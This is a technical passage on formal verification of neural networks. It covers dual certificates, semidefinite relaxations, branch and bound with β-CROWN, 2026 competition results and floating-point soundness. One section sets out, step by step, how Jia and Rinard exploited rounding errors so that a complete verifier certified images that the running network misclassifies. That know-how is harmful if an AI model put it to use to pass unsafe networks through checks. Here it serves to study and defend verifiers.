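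For $z_1 + z_2$ in the small network, the four combinations give 0, 2, 2 and 2, so the method would find $z_1 + z_2 \le 2$. Each constraint found this way can come with its own proof, made up of one dual certificate per combination. In the paper's worked example, joint constraints on two neurons raise the lower bound on a network's output from −0.15 to 0.1, which proves that the output is never negative.

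Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, a complete verifier, and tested it on 344 robustness properties of digit classifiers with at most 800 hidden neurons.

| Constraints used before the search | Properties solved |
|---|---|
| Single-neuron only (DeepPoly) | 202 |
| Joint constraints for two or three neurons | 301 |
| Joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 |

The version with joint constraints for nearly all neurons usually exceeded the time limit of almost four hours. On one network, however, it solved all 36 properties, while the partial version solved 29. The partial version solved 99 more properties than DeepPoly, 65 of them on a single eight-layer network. On many easy properties, the extra constraints only slowed the verifier down.

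### Semidefinite certificates

Another approach uses constraints that multiply variables together. A number $z$ equals $\max(0, s)$ exactly when $z \ge 0$, $z \ge s$ and $z(s - z) = 0$, since the last condition forces $z$ to be either 0 or $s$. The input box gives $x_j^2 \le 1$. As before, we can weight these constraints and add them up, but the remaining terms no longer have to cancel. They only need to form a sum of squares, which is never negative.

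For the small network, the following identity holds for all real values of the variables:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\tfrac{29}{12} - (z_1 + z_2) \;=\;\; & \tfrac15 \big(z_1 + z_2 - \tfrac52\big)^2 + \tfrac56 \big(x_1 - \tfrac25 (z_1 + z_2)\big)^2 + \tfrac13 \big(z_1 - z_2 - x_2\big)^2 \\
& + \tfrac56 \big(1 - x_1^2\big) + \tfrac13 \big(1 - x_2^2\big) \\
& + \tfrac23 \big( z_1 (s_1 - z_1) + z_2 (s_2 - z_2) \big).
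\end{aligned}
$$

The first line on the right contains only squares. Each bracket on the second line is non-negative inside the box. The third line is zero whenever the $z$ values are true ReLU outputs. Therefore $f \le \tfrac{29}{12} \approx 2.417$, which proves the specification $f \le 2.5$ that no certificate based on triangles could prove. The best possible weights for these constraints give $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.414$, so some slack remains.

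A checker tests the signs of the weights and the value of the bound as before. Instead of the equality test, it collects the remaining quadratic terms into a symmetric matrix $M$ and checks that $M$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^\top M v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. In this example, $M$ has five rows, one for each of $x_1$, $x_2$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ and one for the constant. The checker can test $M$ by completing the square for one variable after another. For a dense matrix, the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of variables, a faster increase than for a linear certificate.

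*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced a relaxation of this kind for general ReLU networks. It gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it, which earlier relaxations had struggled to do. Salman and colleagues point out that it is not always tighter than previous relaxations, although the paper describes it that way. When a layer has only one neuron, for example, the triangles can be tighter. The advantage of semidefinite relaxations is that products such as $z_1 z_2$ capture how neurons in the same layer vary together.

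The main disadvantage of semidefinite relaxations is the computation needed to find the weights. The GCP-CROWN paper compares its verifier with SDP-FO, a semidefinite verifier, on 200 images per network. For one digit classifier, SDP-FO certified 43.4% of images and took more than 20 hours per image. GCP-CROWN certified 72.0% in about 20 seconds per image, and attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 76.5%. For a colour-photograph classifier, SDP-FO certified 32.8% and GCP-CROWN certified 48.5%, with a limit of 65.0%. Since GCP-CROWN also splits neurons into cases, these results do not show that linear cuts alone give tighter bounds than a semidefinite relaxation.

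## What does a proof look like when one certificate is not enough?

Cuts and joint constraints tighten the relaxation, but the proof is still a single certificate. The most successful verifiers also use a simpler method called branch and bound. When a bound is too loose, they divide the problem into cases, bound each case separately, and divide again wherever the bound still fails. The resulting proof has one dual certificate for each final case and a tree that shows how the cases cover every allowed input.

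### Three cases for the small network

The specification $f \le 2.5$ is true for the small network, but the linear program's best bound is 3. Split the first neuron into its off and on cases. If $s_1 \le 0$, then $z_1 = 0$ exactly, so the neuron no longer needs a triangle. Only $z_2 \le \tfrac12 s_2 + 1$ remains, and

$$f \le \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2) + 1 \le 2.$$

If $s_1 \ge 0$, then $z_1 = s_1$, and the same triangle gives

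$$f \le (x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2) + 1 = \tfrac32 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + 1 \le 3.$$

The second case is no better than the original problem. At $x = (1, 1)$ the real network has $s_2 = 0$ and $z_2 = 0$, but the triangle still allows $z_2 = 1$. We therefore split the second neuron within this case, which leaves three final cases, the leaves of the tree:

| Leaf | Equations from the splits | Bound on $f$ inside the leaf | Largest value |
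|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1 \le 0$ | $z_1 = 0$ | $\tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 1$ | 2 |
| $s_1 \ge 0$, $s_2 \ge 0$ | $z_1 = s_1$, $z_2 = s_2$ | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| $s_1 \ge 0$, $s_2 \le 0$ | $z_1 = s_1$, $z_2 = 0$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |

Every leaf has a bound of 2, so $f \le 2$ for all inputs, which proves the specification with some margin. The first leaf did not need a split on the second neuron, so the proof has three leaves instead of four.

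### The tree as a proof

Each internal node of a proof tree specifies a neuron $j$ to split. One branch adds the constraint $s_j \le 0$, and the other adds $s_j \ge 0$. Each leaf carries a vector of multipliers. The tree is a valid proof if every leaf's multipliers pass the sign, equality and value tests, using only the original constraints and the split constraints on the path to that leaf.

This is enough because every allowed input leads to a leaf whose constraints all hold when the network runs on that input. At each node of the tree, the path follows the branch that matches the sign of $s_j$, or either branch if $s_j = 0$. Weak duality then gives the leaf's bound for that input.

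The bound for the whole problem is the largest bound among the leaves. This also holds for an unfinished tree, so a verifier can stop at any time and report the largest bound among its current leaves. After the first split in the example, that bound is still 3, although one of the two cases is finished.

Pre-activation bounds proved before any splitting remain valid in every leaf, since a leaf contains only some of the original inputs. A bound proved inside a leaf is valid only in that leaf and in any cases later split from it.

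### A multiplier for the split

The three certificates above put no weight on the inequalities $s_j \le 0$ or $s_j \ge 0$, so the splits helped only by replacing triangles with equations. This wastes information, because a split also restricts the inputs, which can tighten the bounds on other neurons. The backward pass in the earlier sections had no weight for such a restriction. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) added one, the split multiplier $\beta \ge 0$.

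It follows from the equality test. If neuron $j$ is off in the current case, its constraints are $z_j = 0$ and $s_j \le 0$. Give the second one weight $\beta_j$. The variable $s_j$ now appears in its layer equation with weight $\nu_j$ and in the split constraint with weight $\beta_j$, and the two must cancel, so $\nu_j = -\beta_j$. If the neuron is on, its constraints are $z_j = s_j$ and $-s_j \le 0$. The equation passes $\hat\nu_j$ through as before, and the split constraint contributes $-\beta_j$ to the coefficient of $s_j$, so the test requires $\nu_j - \hat\nu_j - \beta_j = 0$. The rule for split neurons is therefore

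$$\nu_j = \begin{cases} -\beta_j & \text{if the case has } s_j \le 0, \\ \hat\nu_j + \beta_j & \text{if the case has } s_j \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

The rules for all other neurons stay the same. The new constraints have zero on the right-hand side, so the formula for the bound changes only in that its last sum now skips the split neurons. With every $\beta_j = 0$, the pass treats the split neurons as ordinary stable ones.

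Take the leaf $s_1 \le 0$ and suppose that we want an upper bound on $z_2 + x_2$. The triangle gives

$$z_2 + x_2 \le \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2) + 1 + x_2 = \tfrac12 (x_1 + x_2) + 1,$$

which is at most 2 over the whole box. But in this leaf $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, and adding that constraint with weight $\tfrac12$ cancels both inputs and leaves a bound of 1. This is the exact maximum, which the network attains at $(1, -1)$. For a general weight, the bound is $1 + |1 - 2\beta|$:

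| $\beta$ | 0 | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on $z_2 + x_2$ | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Every bound in the table is valid. Inside the leaf, $-\beta(x_1 + x_2)$ is never negative, so adding it to the right-hand side cannot make the bound too low. We can then take the maximum over the whole box, which is easy to compute, even though the leaf contains only half of it.

Wang and colleagues optimise $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together by gradient steps, resetting any negative $\beta$ to zero. They prove that, with fixed pre-activation bounds, the best values give the exact optimum of the linear program that includes the split constraints.

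### Thousands of cases in one pass

All the cases use the same network and differ only in their multipliers, their pre-activation bounds and the states of the split neurons. A graphics processor can therefore compute them in the same matrix products. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN handles tens of thousands of cases at once this way.

The effect on speed was very large. On the smallest of three image classifiers, an earlier verifier that used linear programming examined an average of 1,021 subproblems per property in 2,368 seconds. With the same rule for choosing neurons, β-CROWN examined about 510,000 in 226 seconds, and the share of properties that ran out of time fell from 36% to 6%. (The earlier verifier ran on ordinary processors, so this comparison reflects both the algorithm and the hardware.)

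Choosing better splits also helps. De Palma and colleagues introduced a rule that computes the bounds that would follow from splitting each of a few promising neurons and picks the neuron with the best bounds. It reduced the 510,000 subproblems to 208,000, and the average on the deepest of the three networks from 205 to 41.

Branching can recover much of what the triangles lose. On one small convolutional digit classifier, CROWN certified 15.8% of 1,000 images with one pass per image. Branch and bound with β-CROWN certified 72.7%, taking an average of 7 seconds per image. Attacks had shown that no verifier could certify more than 73.2%.

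### Empty cases and completeness

Some combinations of on and off neurons never occur. If we add a third neuron with $s_3 = f - 2.5$ to the small network, the linear program only proves $s_3 \le 0.5$, so the neuron counts as unstable and a verifier may split it. The case with $s_1 \le 0$ and $s_3 \ge 0$ is empty, because the first condition implies $f \le 2$ and the second requires $f \ge 2.5$.

Suppose the verifier has an upper bound of 10 on its objective in this case. Since $s_3 \ge 0$, it may add $\beta s_3$ to the objective. But the other constraints imply $s_3 \le -\tfrac12$, so the bound becomes $10 - \tfrac12 \beta$. The bound reaches zero at $\beta = 20$, and raising $\beta$ further pushes it below any threshold. The multipliers that drive the bound down form a Farkas certificate, which proves that the case contains no inputs.

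Without $\beta$, a verifier might never detect that a case is empty. It could split every neuron and still have a positive bound, but find no counterexample because the case contains none. The earlier method of Xu and colleagues ignored the split constraints in its backward pass, so it needed a linear programming solver to be complete.

Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete for ReLU networks. Once every unstable neuron in a leaf is fixed as on or off, no triangle relaxations remain, and the linear program describes that leaf exactly. There are finitely many such leaves, so the search ends. The proof assumes that the optimiser finds the best multipliers where they are needed, which a fixed number of gradient steps does not guarantee. Completeness is also harder to obtain for activation functions such as the sigmoid, which splitting never makes linear.

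### How large the tree can grow

With $n$ unstable neurons, the tree can have $2^n$ leaves, even when the problem is easy for a person. Suppose we place $m$ copies of the small network side by side, each with its own two inputs, and let $F$ be the sum of their outputs. The true maximum of $F$ is $2m$, but the linear program gives an upper bound of $3m$. The specification $F \le 2.5m$ therefore holds, but the linear program's bound is too loose to prove it.

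A copy contributes 3 to the bound until we split one of its neurons. We ignore the easy cases where both neurons of a copy are off. In the remaining hard cases, a split copy still contributes at least 2, so each path must split at least half of the copies before its bound is low enough. Both branches of each copy's first split contain hard cases, so the tree for $m$ copies has at least $2^{m/2}$ leaves. For 100 copies, this is more than $10^{15}$.

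But three leaves are enough to prove $f \le 2$ for one copy, so proving it separately for all 100 copies and adding the bounds takes only 300 leaves. The tree is enormous because it repeatedly proves the same fact about each copy under different combinations of cases. A verifier could avoid this repetition by proving $z_1 + z_2 \le 2$ once for each copy and adding these inequalities as cuts, which is one reason leading tools combine cutting planes with branching.

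Real trees range from a handful of leaves to hundreds of millions. *Clip-and-Verify* reports that α,β-CROWN examined 7.2 million subproblems for the ACAS Xu benchmark and 142 million for one set of 40 control properties, which took 115 seconds in total, or more than a million subproblems per second. A harder property, the stability of a simulated drone, covered a large range of positions and speeds instead of a small neighbourhood of one input. The verifier did not finish within three days, but with the paper's new method it finished in about 22 hours, using 1.1 billion subproblems. If the 1.1 billion includes every node of a binary tree, just over half of them are leaves, each with its own certificate.

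### Splitting the input, and clipping it

A verifier can also split the input box instead of the neurons. For the small network, it could use three boxes: $x_1 \le 0$; $x_1 \ge 0$ and $x_2 \ge 0$; and $x_1 \ge 0$ and $x_2 \le 0$. Recomputing the pre-activation bounds in each box gives bounds on $f$ of $\tfrac43$, 2.5 and 2.5, which are just enough. Splitting the input works well when the network has few inputs, as controllers often do. An image has thousands of inputs, and halving the range of one pixel hardly changes the bounds.

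The method in *Clip-and-Verify* uses a failed certificate to choose a better division. For the original box, the backward pass gives $f \le x_1 + 2$. This does not prove $f \le 2.5$ everywhere, but it does prove it wherever $x_1 \le \tfrac12$. Only inputs with $x_1 \ge \tfrac12$ remain, so the verifier clips the box to $[\tfrac12, 1] \times [-1, 1]$. There, both neurons have bounds $-\tfrac12$ and 2, and the long sides of their triangles give

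$$f \le \tfrac45 (s_1 + s_2) + \tfrac45 = \tfrac85 x_1 + \tfrac45 \le 2.4.$$

The proof now has two leaves, one for each side of $x_1 = \tfrac12$. The first leaf uses the certificate that failed on the whole box.

When the verifier splits neurons, it can use the split constraints to clip the box in the same way. Implementations usually keep the pre-activation bounds from the start of the search, because recomputing them for every subproblem takes too long. On one network, a full recomputation took about 10 seconds per subproblem, while evaluating the stored linear bounds over the clipped box took 0.3 seconds.

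The more thorough form of the method, which also tightens the bounds of individual neurons, reduced the number of subproblems for the control properties by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. The running time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each subproblem takes more work. On a benchmark of networks for computer systems, the number of subproblems halved but the running time nearly doubled, so the size of a tree is only a rough guide to how long it takes to find.

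### Comparing two runs

Some properties concern two runs of a network. Global robustness, for example, requires that any two inputs in a large region that are within $\varepsilon$ of each other give outputs within $\delta$ of each other. A verifier can make two copies of the network and maximise the difference between their outputs over all such pairs.

Fukuda and colleagues track the difference between the copies at each neuron, both before the ReLU ($\Delta s$) and after it ($\Delta z$). If $\Delta s$ ranges over $[-1, 1]$, the usual relaxation allows $\Delta z = \tfrac12$ at $\Delta s = 0$, although equal inputs to a ReLU always give equal outputs. Splitting on the sign of $\Delta s$ removes this error. On 817 problems, their tool, SABRE, was faster and solved more than methods that split individual neurons.

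This kind of splitting is sound but incomplete. When $\Delta s$ is positive, $\Delta z$ can still lie anywhere between 0 and $\Delta s$, depending on whether each copy's neuron is on, so some slack remains even after the verifier has split every difference.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The 2026 competition best shows the current state of the field. Its main track had 3,373 instances. Each of the three leading tools ran on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the time limit was often around 100 seconds per instance. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN came first by solving 94% of the instances, proving 1,982 specifications and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. Vibecheck, which a small team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92%. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came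 third with 79%.

SuperSimple, which computes bounds without branching, proved only 544 specifications. On malware classifiers it proved 120, one fewer than α,β-CROWN, so a single certificate was almost always enough there. On ACAS Xu it proved 54, while the three leading tools proved all 139 true specifications and refuted the other 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per specification. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, some properties took days and some runs never finished.

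The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on a selection of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | fully connected | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | fully connected | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | convolutional, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
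| CIFAR-100 | residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | residual | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet (VGG16) | convolutional | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for the largest network, but some of these allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves few neurons unstable. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet they account for 77 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved. Their attention layers contain more complicated operations than ReLUs, and their instances allow every pixel to change by one brightness level. Another 113 unsolved instances come from four other sets of image classifiers. α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks.

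These shares depend heavily on how each benchmark's proposers chose its instances. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the sets for the transformers, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and removed images that a plain backward pass could already certify. A new benchmark of networks trained for certification deliberately includes instances on which α,β-CROWN had run for 1,000 seconds without an answer, and the tool solved 63% of the benchmark's instances. The designer drew them from 60,000 properties, of which only 5% had timed out, although the share reached 14% for one wide network. That network had higher clean accuracy than its narrower counterpart but lower certified accuracy, partly because of the timeouts.

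A secondary track included properties that compare two networks, which the competition's older specification format could not express. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances of a benchmark that compares ACAS Xu networks, proving 46 and refuting 4. PyRAT solved 40 instances and Vibecheck solved 38.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances in the vision transformer benchmark and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks. But the competition rejects a claimed proof only when another tool produces a counterexample, and this benchmark leaves out images for which an attack had found one. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, and ACT lost points for 10 incorrect verdicts on two other benchmarks. Verifiers do not yet have to submit their proof trees, so we cannot tell from the results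 whether the 77 specifications that α,β-CROWN left open are true.

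## Does the bound survive floating-point rounding?

Weak duality is a theorem about real numbers, but solvers and networks compute with floating-point numbers. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits (about 7 decimal digits) and double precision keeps 53 (about 16), so almost every operation rounds its result. Rounding causes two problems. The verifier's multipliers and bounds are slightly wrong, so its certificate may fail the equality test or give too low a value. The deployed network also rounds, so it computes a slightly different function from the real-valued network in the proof, and even an exact certificate may not apply to it.

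### Repairing inexact multipliers

Suppose a solver returns 0.49 instead of ½ as the weight on $s_1 = x_1 + x_2$ in the small network, so that the certificate fails the equality test. Neumaier and Shcherbina published a simple repair in 2004, which works whenever every variable has a known finite range. Let $r = c - A^\top y$ be the residual, the amount by which the equality test fails. For any $y \ge 0$ and any feasible $v$ with $\underline{v}_j \le v_j \le \overline{v}_j$,

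$$c^\top v = y^\top A v + r^\top v \;\le\; y^\top b + \sum_j \max\big( r_j \underline{v}_j, \; r_j \overline{v}_j \big).$$

The repair keeps the inexact weights and pays for the residual with the worst value that each variable could take.

In the example, the input limits are themselves ranges, so we leave out the weight on $x_1 \le 1$ and let the repair handle it. The other four weighted constraints add up to

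$$f \le 2 + 0.01\,s_1 + 0.99\,x_1 - 0.01\,x_2 \le 2 + 0.02 + 0.99 + 0.01 = 3.02.$$

The bound of 3.02 is valid and still proves $f \le 3.5$. If we keep the old weight of 1 on $x_1 \le 1$, the repair gives 3.04, because it adds a weight of 0.01 on the opposite limit, $-x_1 \le 1$. Lowering both weights by 0.01 brings the bound back to 3.02. Steffy and Wolter's method in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* includes the same clean-up step.

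The repair also works for Farkas certificates. Adding the violation $f \ge 3.5$ to the repaired inequality gives $0 \le -0.48$, which is still a contradiction.

When all $n$ variables have finite ranges, the calculation takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, according to Keil's slides *Verified Linear Programming*. The repair usually adds little slack. Linear programming solvers typically stop once each residual is below about $10^{-6}$, so for 1,000 variables with values of at most 10, the added slack is at most 0.01.

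Wide or missing ranges are the method's main weakness. In Steffy and Wolter's collection of 59 integer programs, 31 had at least one variable without a finite range. Neural networks have no missing ranges, since interval arithmetic gives every neuron a finite one, but wide ranges in deep networks still multiply the residual.

Steffy and Wolter's alternative, which does not need ranges, projects the inexact multipliers onto the solutions of the equality test, then moves them towards a known interior point of the dual until no weight is negative. The slow part runs once, at the root of a branch-and-bound tree, and every later case reuses the result. At the root, one version came within a relative error of $10^{-9}$ of the exact optimum on 55 of the 59 problems and failed on two.

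### Rounding in a safe direction

The repaired bound is a sum, and a computer can round that sum down. The floating-point standard offers directed rounding, which lets a program round each result up or down instead of to the nearest number. If interval arithmetic rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, its intervals always enclose the exact value. If we compute the residual as an interval and round the final sum up, the bound is valid without exact arithmetic.

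A network with one input $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ shows the difference:

$$a = \max(0, \, x + 10^8), \qquad s = a - 10^8.$$

In real arithmetic, $s = x$. Near $10^8$, single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so a verifier that rounds to nearest computes $a = 10^8$ at both ends of the range. It then computes that $s$ is always 0 and certifies the false specification $s \le 0.5$. Directed rounding gives bounds of 99,999,992 and 100,000,008 on $a$, and therefore bounds of −8 and 8 on $s$, which are correct but too wide to be useful.

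Interval arithmetic needs at least twice as many operations, and the standard matrix routines on graphics processors round to nearest. A verifier can instead run the ordinary routine and add a proved error margin. If $\eta$ is the largest relative error of one operation ($2^{-24}$ in single precision), then, apart from underflow, the error in a sum of $n$ products is at most

$$\frac{n\eta}{1 - n\eta} \sum_j |w_j z_j|,$$

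whatever the order of the additions. For the 784 pixels of a digit image, the factor in front of the sum is about $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$. The verifier needs a second matrix product for the absolute values.

Researchers have also made mistakes in the formulas themselves. In *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds*, Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues found sign errors in two of the formulas that Neumaier and Shcherbina printed. Dozens of papers had cited the work without reporting the errors, which were discovered when an optimisation package gave contradictory results. On a small portfolio problem with a maximum of 18,000, the printed formulas gave a supposed upper bound of about 3,023, while the corrected ones gave 18,963. Guilbeau and colleagues recommend an interval arithmetic package, which needs a simpler formula than hand-written directed rounding does.

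Steffy and Wolter's paper has a similar slip, which swaps the corrections for the upper and lower limits. If we maximise a single variable $z$ between 0 and 2 and start with all weights at zero, the residual is 1 and the correct repair gives $z \le 2$, but the printed version gives $z \le 0$. A test on the small network would miss the swap, because the ranges of $s_1$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are all symmetric around zero and the result would still be 3.02.

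### Exact fractions

Rational arithmetic avoids rounding by storing every number as a fraction of whole numbers. The time and memory it needs depend on how long those whole numbers become. A single-precision weight is a whole number of at most 24 binary digits times a power of two. Each layer multiplies by one such weight, adding about 24 digits, so a pass through seven layers might need a few hundred digits, which is manageable.

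The slopes $u/(u-l)$ are worse, because their denominators differ from neuron to neuron. Adding 1,000 such fractions can produce a common denominator with tens of thousands of digits. But a valid relaxation does not need that exact slope. For any $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, the line

$$z \le \kappa s + \max\big( {-\kappa l}, \; (1 - \kappa) u \big)$$

lies on or above the ReLU at both $l$ and $u$, and hence everywhere between them. We can therefore choose a nearby fraction whose denominator is a power of two. With $l = -1$ and $u = 2$, replacing the slope $\tfrac23$ by $\tfrac{171}{256}$ raises the line by only 0.004 at $s = 2$.

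Finding the multipliers in exact arithmetic takes much longer than checking them. Exact solvers usually use a floating-point solver to find which constraints hold with equality at the optimum, then solve those constraints as equations in exact fractions. Steffy and Wolter report that this slows a single linear program only moderately, but slows a branch-and-bound search much more when done at every node.

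Newer solvers therefore mix the two kinds of arithmetic. Borst, Eifler and Gleixner (2024), in *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis*, added two techniques to an exact integer-programming solver. One uses the constraints to narrow the variables' ranges, and the other extracts reusable information from dual proofs. Both use floating-point numbers with safe rounding. Together they improved performance on a standard benchmark by 23% while keeping every result provably correct.

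### The dual network needs no repair

For fixed slopes and pre-activation bounds, the dual network's exact multipliers satisfy the equality test by construction, but a computer stores only approximations of these multipliers. Because the bound is an explicit formula, a verifier can account for rounding error by evaluating the whole backward pass in interval arithmetic and taking the upper end of the result. It must also round each $l$ down and each $u$ up before using them in a triangle relaxation.

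The rule for $\nu$ depends on the sign of $\hat{\nu}$, but an interval around $\hat{\nu}$ may contain zero, which leaves the sign undetermined. The verifier can avoid this problem by treating the stored values of $\nu$ as the free multipliers of Dvijotham and colleagues' dual, where every choice is valid. Only the final evaluation then needs safe rounding. With weights of 0.49 and ½ in the small network, the input contributes 1, the first neuron $\max(0.98, 0, 1.02) = 1.02$ and the second neuron 1. The total is 3.02, the same as the repair gives.

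### The deployed network is a different function

Even a verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly proves a statement only about the real-valued network. In the example with $10^8$, a single-precision device outputs 0 for every $x$, while a double-precision device with the same weights outputs almost exactly $x$. A specification such as $s \le 0.5$ therefore holds for the first device and fails for the second.

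The order of operations has a similar effect. In single precision, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ equals 0, but $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ equals 1. Libraries sum a layer's terms in different orders, so the same network can give different outputs on different hardware.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can exploit rounding to build networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. This matters when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

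Attackers do not always need to build the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked networks that they had trained normally for robustness on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on integer programming, and looked for images that it wrongly certified:

1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. At a brightness less than $10^{-7}$ lower, the certification failed.
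2. Within the allowed changes to that image, they found the input with the smallest margin.
3. They made random changes of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per pixel to this input, staying within the allowed set, until the running network misclassified it.

Rounding makes the last step possible. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by up to $10^{-6}$, the outputs fluctuated irregularly, although no ReLU switched on or off. They found wrongly certified images for all five convolution implementations they tried, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. Each implementation had its own pattern of errors and needed its own search.

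The attacker can nearly always complete the first step, because the worst-case margin changes continuously with the image. If the margin is positive for one image and negative for another, some image in between has a positive margin as small as the attacker likes. Errors of this size are harmless for images with a much larger margin. Jia and Rinard also fooled CROWN, but for that attack they chose the network's architecture and weights.

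They argue that parameter tuning and ad hoc patches cannot solve the problem. A fixed safety margin, for example, might protect a normally trained network, but the example with $10^8$ has an error of 1, and an attacker can make the error arbitrarily large by using larger constants. The margin has to come from an analysis of the particular network.

### Adding the device's errors to the certificate

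Dual certificates can include such an analysis. Suppose we can prove that the device computes each neuron's input $s_j$ with an error of at most $e_j$. We then replace the layer equation by two inequalities,

$$-e_j \;\le\; s_j - (Wz + b)_j \;\le\; e_j .$$

A multiplier $\nu_j$ on the equation becomes a weight of $|\nu_j|$ on one of these inequalities, depending on its sign. The equality test does not change, and the bound increases by

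$$\sum_j |\nu_j|\, e_j .$$

The sum runs over all layers, including the output. The ReLU adds no error, because taking the maximum with zero requires no rounding. The pre-activation bounds must also allow for rounding errors, so the verifier adds the same kind of term when it computes them.

In single precision, the error is at most $6 \times 10^{-8}$ at each hidden neuron of the small network and at most $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ at the output. Weighting these errors by ½, ½ and 1 raises the bound from 3 to less than 3.0000002, so the deployed network satisfies $f \le 3.5$. In the example with $10^8$, the first addition can be off by 4 and has weight 1, so the bound on $s$ rises from 1 to 5. That certificate is therefore of little use for a single-precision device.

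The error limits must match the software that runs the network. The formula for sums of products covers any order of addition, but not the Winograd algorithm, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors. Some certification tools already account for errors in plain sums of products. Jia and Rinard expected that their approach could extend to Winograd, but noted that nobody had studied how well it would work.

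They also suggest verifying quantised networks, which compute with small whole numbers. Adding whole numbers is exact as long as the result fits in memory, so the order of the additions does not matter and every correct implementation gives the same output.

### Testing verifiers on known answers

Rounding errors in a verifier are hard to notice because the right answer is usually unknown. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, constructed networks whose robustness follows from a short argument that does not depend on any verifier. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, has nine such constructions. One of them uses pairs of neurons with inputs

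$$s_1 = w^\top(x - \hat{x}) + \gamma, \qquad s_2 = -w^\top(x - \hat{x}) + \gamma .$$

The two inputs add up to $2\gamma$, so the larger one is at least $\gamma$. The correct class's score is the smallest of these maxima over all pairs, and every other class scores 0, so the correct class's score exceeds every other score by at least $\gamma$ for every $x$. But both neurons can be unstable, and a relaxation that treats them separately allows both to be off at once. The experiments used values of $\gamma$ as small as $10^{-5}$.

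Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 robust instances, with a limit of 600 seconds each.

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly reported a violation | No answer | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

They attribute many of the eight wrong reports to numerical tolerances. A solver usually accepts tiny constraint violations, so it may accept a "counterexample" that falls slightly short of a real one. Several verifiers made this mistake when the allowed change was 0.999 times the smallest change that could alter the network's answer.

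These errors make a safe network look unsafe. In a separate test on networks that were not robust, one verifier made the more dangerous error of reporting that some of them were. A programming bug caused this, not rounding. The verifier has to rule out every wrong class, but one of its preliminary steps kept only the result for the last class it checked. If an earlier class could win but the last could not, the verifier could declare the network robust. Troxell and colleagues reported the bug without naming the verifier in their paper, and the verifier's developers have fixed it.

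Some labels in the benchmark are more certain than others. For 31 instances, the labels depend on an integer-programming solver, and such solvers normally use floating-point arithmetic. A gap of 0.1% is probably larger than the solver's error, but some instances come within 0.01% of the limit. For another 22, which use polynomials instead of ReLUs, the labels depend on a search from 50 random starting points that found no violation, which doesn't prove that none exists. The remaining 172 have mathematical proofs, but these apply to the networks in exact real arithmetic, not to what a device computes.

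### Which counterexamples count?

The annual competition uses counterexamples to settle disagreements between verifiers. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, and two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In the small network, $f \le 2.00005$ holds on the box. But the input $(1.0001, 0)$, just outside the box, gives $f = 2.0002$, and a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ on the input would make it a valid counterexample.

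In 2026, the organisers removed the tolerance on the input. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and checked the output. If the input satisfied its constraints exactly and the output violated the specification exactly, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had claimed a proof lost points. If the output fell short of a violation by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the input still received full points, but tools that had claimed a proof lost none.

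Two tools can therefore give contradictory answers and both earn full points. For the specification $f \le 2.00005$, the input $(1, 0)$ is inside the box and gives $f = 2$, which is within $10^{-4}$ of a violation. A tool that submits this input as a counterexample scores as much as one that proves the specification. The organisers accept this compromise because ONNX Runtime and the tool that found a genuine counterexample near the boundary might compute slightly different outputs for it.

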